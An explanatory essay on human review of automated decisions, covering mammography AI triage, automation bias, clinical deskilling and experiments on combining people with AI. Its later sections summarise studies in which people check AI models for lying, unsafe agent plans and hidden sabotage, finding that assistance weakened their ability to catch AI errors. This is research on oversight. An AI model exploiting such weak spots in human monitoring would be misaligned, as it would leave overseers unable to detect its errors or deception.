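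The choice of model can matter a lot even when the average error rate is low. The Russian technology outlet iXBT, in *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), reports on an Israeli study that tested six commercial models on 225 written scenarios. On average, the models recommended an unnecessary test or treatment 5.4% of the time and wrongly refused a necessary one 0.6% of the time. Most of the unnecessary recommendations were for thyroid ultrasounds and routine electrocardiograms. In disputed situations, one model recommended an unnecessary test less than 10% of the time, while another did so 80% of the time.

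Doctors disagree about some of these tests too. American specialist bodies give conflicting advice on small thyroid nodules, so a patient's treatment already depends partly on which doctor they see. If a health service let one model order the tests, every patient with such a nodule would get that model's answer. An unnecessary ultrasound does little harm itself, but it can lead to a biopsy or an operation the patient did not need. A service using the model that errs 80% of the time would order about 8,000 unnecessary tests for every 10,000 people it saw in these disputed situations, and no doctor would have to approve them.

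## Cancer screening with and without a human reader

An unnecessary ultrasound gives someone another chance to look at the patient, but a woman whose mammogram is wrongly read as normal goes home and may not have another mammogram for two years. Breast screening programmes have tried software with two readers, with one reader and on its own. Large trials have measured how many cancers these arrangements find on average, but there is much less evidence on how they fail.

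### Two readers and three jobs for software

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a consensus conference may decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

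Human readers still miss some visible cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers, which appear after a normal screen and before the next one is due. Radiologists could see signs of cancer on 37 of the earlier mammograms (31%), though such signs are easier to find in hindsight.

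Software can mark suspicious areas for a reader, decide whether an examination gets one reader or two, or clear low-risk examinations so that nobody reads them. Marking is decision support. When software decides the number of readers, it does so by itself, but a person still decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Clearing is full automation for the women whose images the software clears, although it can't recall anyone.

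### Marks on the image

Older marking software, known as computer-aided detection, had mixed results at best. A 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, notes that in several studies introducing it could make radiologists perform worse. Newer software seems to do better on average. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls.

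In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps determine the next step in a woman's care. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

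| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who accepted every suggestion in the set of 40 would have chosen the right category 70% of the time. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The other groups replaced more right suggestions than wrong ones, even though the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

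The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by using real mistakes made by commercial software. Ten readers from England's public screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

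With the software on, they also moved their eyes to slightly fewer places per second when reading the missed cancers. An earlier eye-tracking study helps to explain this. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. RSNA reports that the 12 radiologists in that study were more accurate with the software. Focusing on flagged areas saves effort when the marks are right, but it could make a reader miss a cancer that has no mark.

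Surprisingly, the software's false alarms did not mislead Taib's readers in the same way. Among healthy women whose images the software had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared them 39% of the time with the marks and only 21% without. One possible reason is that each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software had put three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged it unaided, but only two did with the marks.

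The researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark. But software that makes more marks also takes longer to use. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

This was a pilot study in which the unaided round always came first and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so the size of the drop may not carry over to routine screening. Readers who expect about one cancer in every 150 women may also behave differently from those reading a set in which two-thirds of the women have cancer.

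### Sorting between one reader and two

The best evidence on sorting comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

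*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that appeared between screens or within two years. The analysis left out 19 women.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
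| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

It is uncertain whether AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did show this. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the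 trial reported these differences only descriptively.

Screening found 76 additional cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about that many. Most of the 76 would presumably have turned up later, perhaps at the next screen, and finding them early may well help. But some might never have harmed the woman, and detecting these still raises the measured sensitivity, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients.

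MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Detection was also higher with AI in Danish and German programmes, though these did not randomise women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark's programme and was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

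### Does sorting keep the reader's judgement independent?

In principle, sorting examinations should interfere with a reader less than marking them does. If the software only decides how many people read an examination, and they see neither its marks nor its score, each of them still has to search the whole breast. If the software underestimates a cancer, the examination gets one independent reading instead of two. With marks, the reader knows what the software found before forming an opinion.

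MASAI can't show whether this advantage is real, because its software both sorted examinations and marked them. A radiologist reading a low-scoring examination could also see that the software had marked little or nothing. Even without marks, a radiologist who knows that an examination has been sorted to a single reader might be reassured and look less carefully. None of these trials compared sorting alone with marking alone on the cancers that the software missed. The drop from 71% to 39% in Taib and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence that hiding the marks would help.

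In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software acted as a third reader and could send an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. When the researchers counted only one radiologist and the software, detection was at least as good as with two radiologists (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). A programme can therefore replace one radiologist with software without letting the software influence the other. By contrast, the doctors who pasted their own diagnoses into a conversation with an AI lost much of the value of a second opinion.

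Sorting also depends on a threshold, and a software update can change which women score above it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have halved the share of these cancers that went to a single reader, but another update could make the scores worse.

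### Clearing examinations that nobody reads

Spain's AITIC study went further than MASAI by testing a strategy in which no human read low-risk examinations. The trial registration by the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba proposed that radiologists read only examinations with a Transpara score above 7. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI-supported strategy treated low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

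Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography. In women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

The rise in detection must have come from the third of examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because low-risk examinations that were cleared without a reader couldn't lead to a diagnosis. A programme could therefore find more cancers in that third, miss a smaller number among the women it cleared, and still report a higher overall detection rate. If it used AI support on the high-risk examinations and kept a reader for the others, it might find even more cancers, though it would save less work.

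It is less clear whether software could replace readers entirely. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software's own selections led to about as many detected cancers as double reading did (a ratio of 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04), but people at the consensus conference still reviewed those examinations. A retrospective study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* found that software working alone had lower sensitivity than the average radiologist (84.6% against 87.2%) and lower specificity too. Sensitivity rose to 89.8% when the software cleared the examinations it rated as normal and helped radiologists with the rest. This suggests the software is more dependable on the clearest cases than on all cases together.

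### A missed cancer with and without a second look

Suppose the software gives a low score to 100 cancers and marks none of them. Taib and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how many of them each arrangement would still find.

| Who reads the images | Cancers found out of 100 that the software missed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| One reader who sees the software's marks | About 39 |
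| One reader who doesn't | About 71 |
| Two independent readers who don't | Up to about 92 |

The last figure is probably too high because it assumes that the readers miss different cancers. A cancer that is hard for one to see is probably hard for the other. All these rates also come from readers who saw unusually many cancers. But the order of the rates seems right, and a reader who sees the marks is much better than no reader.

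When screening misses a woman's cancer, her diagnosis comes late and treatment may be harder, whether the software missed it alone or a radiologist missed it too. A human reader affects how many women this happens to and how soon the screening programme finds out.

Suppose a clinic replaces its mammography machines and the software scores the new images too low. If a radiologist reads every examination, they will find more cancers than usual in women with low scores, and a programme that tracks this number could notice the rise within weeks. If nobody reads low-scoring examinations, the first sign may be that screening finds fewer cancers than usual, which can look like good luck or a healthier group of women. Stronger evidence would come only when the missed cancers began to cause symptoms, which could take a year or two. Allegheny's hypothetical automatic cutoff would have had the same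 problem, because nobody would have visited the families whose reports it closed.

A programme without readers could shorten this delay by checking a random sample of cleared examinations. In a study as large as AITIC, the software might clear about 20,000 examinations. If a fault made it miss half of the roughly 230 cancers among them, a radiologist who read 1,000 cleared examinations would see about six women with cancer and might recognise four. That would be enough to raise suspicion in a group that should contain very few cancers. The same sample would probably not reveal a fault that made the software miss only a few cancers.

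The images are usually still available, so staff can run all the cleared examinations through corrected software and recall the women it now flags. By then, though, some of the cancers will have grown.

A fault that makes the scores too high is much gentler than one that makes them too low, because the software sends more examinations to radiologists, who soon notice the extra work.

### What colonoscopy suggests about deskilling

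All these safeguards assume that radiologists can still read well without help. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In a review of 44 randomised trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used such software and in 36.7% when they did not.

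Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with the 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the first group and 22.4% in the second, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had learned to work without the software.

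The study was observational, so factors other than deskilling could explain the result. The two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation, and although the researchers adjusted for such differences, others may have remained. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do much of their searching. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas with no loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

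Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have changed how they searched, for example by waiting for a mark to appear. That would be easier to reverse, but a patient examined without the software would be no better off in the meantime.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can rely on the software may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. In a reply printed with their letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating. They also raised an awkward possibility about the randomised trials. If doctors in those trials had become worse at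 working without software, the comparison would exaggerate how much the software helped.

A later trial found no clear loss among less experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using the software, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after losing it. After adjustment, the odds of finding one were almost the same at the end as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The interval does not rule out a modest loss, but it does rule out one as large as the 31% fall in adjusted odds in Poland. Both results could be correct, because the trials measured different things and inexperienced doctors have less skill to lose. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reasonably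 calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

### The day the software fails

A programme's detection rate can rise for years while its staff become worse at finding cancers unaided. If the software then stops marking a certain kind of cancer, the catch rate in the review formula will be lower than when the programme decided that human review was an adequate safeguard. Automation bias makes this worse, because readers have no warning that they need to look more carefully than usual.

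van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the software switched off. These sessions have a cost, since some patients may miss out on help that works. Simulated cases, or old mammograms with known outcomes, avoid that problem and would also give a hospital a current estimate of how many of the software's mistakes its readers would catch.

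To go back to human reading, a programme needs enough radiologists as well as skilled ones. MASAI's AI group needed about 61,000 readings and the standard group almost 110,000, so a programme that switched off the software and returned to double reading would need nearly 80% more readings from its radiologists. After a change like AITIC's, it would need about 2.7 times as many as it did with the software. Even radiologists who had kept all their skill couldn't do that much extra work at short notice, and a programme that had left posts unfilled would have to delay screening or give up the second reader.

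## What reviews and controlled experiments find about people and machines combined

The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that doctors lose skill when they use software, but a later trial found no clear loss. Experiments on people and machines often disagree like this, partly because the tasks, software and participants differ. Reviews that pool many experiments are less likely to mislead, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some researchers have studied how well people cope when automation breaks down, and others have studied whether a person with a machine is more accurate on average than either alone, but few experiments have tested both.

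### When the automation breaks down

The best-known review of what happens when automation fails is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks such as controlling aircraft and running industrial processes. It found that more automation helped people while it worked and left them worse off when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

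The reviewers could not average effect sizes because few of the original papers reported them. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance, and treated two conditions as tied on performance if the difference was not statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using a statistic called Kendall's tau.

If there are no ties, tau is the share of all possible pairs of conditions in which the more automated one did better, minus the share in which it did worse. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If the more automated condition did better in two of them and worse in the third, tau would be 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 to 1.

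The average tau was 0.51 for routine work, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, across nine. Ignoring ties, these averages roughly correspond to the more automated condition doing better in three out of four pairs during routine work and worse in two out of three after a breakdown.

Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, regardless of its size. It could be −0.34 whether operators took one second longer to recover or wrecked the plant. The two averages therefore can't show whether the routine gains are worth the losses, which depends on how often the automation breaks down and how much harm each breakdown does.

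"Breakdown" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that the automation stopped completely and the operators had to do the task by hand. Somebody notices such a stop at once, which is one feature of a gentle failure. Errors at Allegheny County's hotline were harder to notice because a wrong score looked exactly like a right one.

Some of the 18 experiments included silent wrong advice, but the reviewers counted following it as a loss of situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is going on. Awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average tau of −0.29. That figure combines mistakes caused by wrong advice with results from questionnaires and other tests of what operators knew. Five of the 11 experiments pointed to a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two pointed to a gain. The reviewers counted the icing experiment only towards the routine figure,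 although its most striking result was how often pilots stalled when the aid was wrong.

Losses after a breakdown seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. The reviewers looked separately at six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, and the average tau for recovery was −0.90. The reviewers suggest that people who choose each action themselves keep better track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over. This is plausible and fits the pilots' results with the two icing displays. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery from a breakdown, and members of the reviewers' team ran both, so the average of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it appears.

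The reviewers also doubted the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation. Each increase in automation seemed to make recovery a little harder, so they found no degree below which it was free of risk.

### Do the results hold for professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the participants were students doing tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

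In those four experiments, more automation improved routine performance for the pilots in the icing experiment, made it worse in an experiment on routing unmanned aircraft, and had no clear effect in the other two. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect. One null result is far too little to show that professionals recover just as well with more automation, but it leaves the meta-analysis with almost no direct evidence that they recover worse.

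Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that ranking systems by their degree of automation helps the people who design and use them. Several airlines wrote policies that defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, but later dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many combinations that can't be ranked in a simple order. At a drilling industry workshop in 2014, a software architect asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes. These are reasonable complaints about the ranking as a design tool, but they give little evidence about how well people recover from a breakdown.

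Jamieson and Skraaning also had results from professional crews in a nuclear control room simulator, although they had not originally planned that experiment as a test of the lumberjack effect. A computerised system guided the crews through procedures, with one of three degrees of automation or none. In 2019, the researchers reported that more automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and that the crews' awareness improved. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

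Wickens and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied in 2020. Their main objection is that the failure was in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve did not close while the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system, but the computerised procedures kept working and could easily have helped the crews to deal with it. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to crash or recommend a wrong step.

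They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They noted that it had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that the crews' own ratings suggested more automation left them further out of the loop, as the lumberjack model predicts.

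The objection about the valve seems to rule out using this experiment to reject the effect. But it does not show that the effect is as strong among professionals as among students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. The nuclear experiment is still useful because it suggests that a highly automated aid need not make people worse at handling equipment faults, as long as the aid itself is working.

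None of this research compares supervised automation with full automation. Every participant was there to take over, so the experiments can't show how much damage a breakdown would have done with nobody present.

### Average accuracy in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. The experiments were selected from an initial 5,126 papers. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

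They used Hedges' g to put accuracy, speed and quality scores on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
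| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than the stronger of the two alone. A hospital that only compares doctors with and without software could see an improvement and not realise that the software alone would have scored higher.

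Adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone. The medical trials mostly fit this pattern, including those on skin disease and sepsis.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the combination. If a person and an AI are about equally good, luck partly determines which scores higher in a particular experiment, so the higher score slightly overstates the winner's ability. This bias could account for part of the −0.23, but probably not for a loss as large as −0.54.

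The experiments also varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between set options (−0.27) and seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or an image (+0.19, though this could be chance). About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing between options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although researchers have worked extensively on both.

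In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (+0.22), but the interval, −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. The review is therefore good evidence about asking people to approve or change an AI's answer, but poor evidence about giving each the parts they do best.

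The review found that people and AI did well together when the AI was the weaker partner. But it compared different tasks, not the same system before and after a fault, so it doesn't show that people will compensate when a system suddenly gets worse. Someone who has worked for a year with an AI that is nearly always right may keep trusting it when it becomes the weaker partner.

### Fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds

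Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study showing that the same arrangement can help or hurt, depending on the task. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and identified birds in photographs in the other. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy.

| Who answered | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% right | 73% right |
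| People alone | 55% right | 81% right |
| People with AI | 69% right | 90% right |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks. People using the AI made 31 errors per 100 hotel reviews, four more than the AI alone, so they must have introduced four more errors than they corrected. The averages don't show whether they corrected three and introduced seven, or corrected ten and introduced fourteen.

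On the bird task, people working with the AI made 10 errors per 100, compared with the AI's 27. They therefore avoided at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also got wrong some cases that the AI had right.

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, combining the two could have helped about as much on the hotel reviews as on the birds. Both would be wrong on about 12 of every 100 hotel reviews and five of every 100 birds, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds right. That is about 15 points above the better of the two on the reviews and 14 on the birds. People with the AI gained nine of the 14 points on the birds and none of the 15 on the reviews.

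Most of the room for improvement on the hotel reviews came from luck. A review is either fake or genuine, so a coin toss would be right half the time, including on half of the AI's errors. People who are right 55% of the time do hardly better than that and have little idea which of their answers to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. The bird results fit this explanation, though the study did not test it directly.

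### Human answers that the software could not pick out

If people are poor at deciding when to trust themselves, perhaps software could decide for them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The people and the AI separately answered questions on specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. A program then chose between their answers, mainly by comparing how confident each one was.

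The AI got 68.9% of the 952 test questions right. People's most common answer was right on 49.9%. That answer was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. The best version of the program reached 69.3%.

The review formula applies here if a "catch" means replacing the AI's wrong answer with a person's right one. The AI's error rate was 31.1%, and people had the right answer for 8.9 of those 31.1 percentage points, so the program could have caught at most about 29% of the AI's errors. Doing so without changing any right answers to wrong ones would have gained roughly 85 questions, but the program gained only about four after subtracting the right answers it lost.

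The program failed because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Since the AI's answer was usually more likely to be right, the program used it on 93% to 99% of all questions.

A gain of 0.4 points could also be due to chance. The researchers estimated that their study had a 5.4% probability of detecting a real gain that small, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have been right in more of the cases the AI got wrong.

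Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. They improved mainly by copying the AI's right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it had answered wrongly.

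Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with some questions about facts and long documents, but it didn't help with detecting deception. When asked whether the assistant in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening. None of them covered the assistant's behaviour, so people had no chance to correct the AI's mistake.

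### How assistance changed people's corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 questions. Many questions involved checking AI systems, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted.

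Without assistance, people answered 62.5% of questions correctly and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, answered 65.3% correctly. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would give a score of 78.0%.

People and the AI were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Even so, people were a more independent check than a second AI. On held-out questions, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini was 0.60. If a company replaces its human reviewers with a second model, the two models may therefore often miss the same things.

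The 78% is easy to overrate, for the same reason as the room for improvement on the hotel reviews. If every question had only two possible answers, someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and a coin flip would score 83%. Some questions had more than two, so the comparison isn't exact, but part of the apparent room for improvement probably comes from lucky guesses that no method could exploit. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks on which AI models still made many mistakes.

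One kind of assistance showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. The other used Gemini to split the question into parts, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. If the person's answer is final, the results give both rates in the review formula.

| What people saw | AI used for comparison | Catch rate | False override rate | People's accuracy |
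|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Sonnet (65.3% right) | 36.7% | About 24% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | About 16% | 61.7% |
| No assistance | Gemini (about 63.4% right) | 36.2% | About 22% | 62.5% |
| Question split into parts | Gemini | 21.8% | About 11% | 64.5% |

With either kind of assistance, people correctly answered far fewer of the questions the AI got wrong, but they also made fewer mistakes on the questions it got right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by only a point or two. Splitting the question up even raised people's accuracy slightly above Gemini's. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that splitting the question up had helped, and would miss that people had become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

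A fault in the AI would not have affected unassisted people, who never saw its answers and would still have got about 62.5% right. If the fault made the AI wrong on 70% of questions and the rates in the table stayed the same, people with candidate answers would get about 40% right, and people with the split-up questions about 42%. The real figures might be higher, because a badly broken AI would also get easy questions wrong, and people would be more likely to notice those mistakes.

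In a test of robot-like agents, people also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans when they had assistance. They recognised 89.7% without it, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the split-up questions. Assistance made them better at recognising the safe plans, but wrongly approving an unsafe plan is usually much worse than wrongly questioning a safe one.

The candidate answers were meant to let people spot a better alternative, and their order was random so that nobody would simply pick the first. This did not work very well. On the lying questions, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time. Obedience doesn't explain this, because they couldn't see which answer the AI preferred. The explanation for the preferred answer may have been more convincing, or the wrong answers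 the AI tended to prefer may also have seemed plausible to people.

Choosing between the finished answers did not help much either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. They also gave a language model written rules about which kinds of question suit people, based on patterns Xu and colleagues had found. For example, people were good at detecting everyday fraud, while the AI was better at detecting sabotage hidden in routine technical work. Average accuracy with these rules was about the same as with the AI alone.

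The comparison between conditions is observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate online study, with different people in each condition for any one set of questions. They have no record of assigning people at random, so those who received assistance may have been less careful to begin with. The AI answers used for comparison came from the models working alone and sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting people.

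Small differences in how people's answers were collected also affected the results. The researchers' software initially threw out a quarter of the unassisted answers to one set of questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format. Until the researchers corrected it, this error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting those questions up. The catch rate fell by about 15 points with two methods and two models, which is harder to attribute to an accident, but a randomised experiment would be much better evidence that assistance caused the fall.

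### Counting the same evidence twice

One reason people combine badly with machines may be that they treat agreement as independent confirmation even when both judgments rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who suspects a tumour on a blurred X-ray may feel much surer after hearing that an AI agrees, although the AI looked at the same blurred image.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI each estimating an unknown quantity from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats its estimate as independent of their own, and so counts the shared clues twice.

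The model measures how informative a source is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's clues and a that of the AI's. The average squared errors are then

person alone: 1/(p + h)

AI alone: 1/(p + a)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

1/T is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent. The second part is the extra error from their overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

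In the following example, p and h are both 1, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues.

| AI's precision (a) | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.77 | Person alone |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse, because it adds little new information and leads them to double count what they already knew, which makes them overconfident. A somewhat better AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.11, the person does more harm than good by mixing in their own estimate, so automation is better on average.

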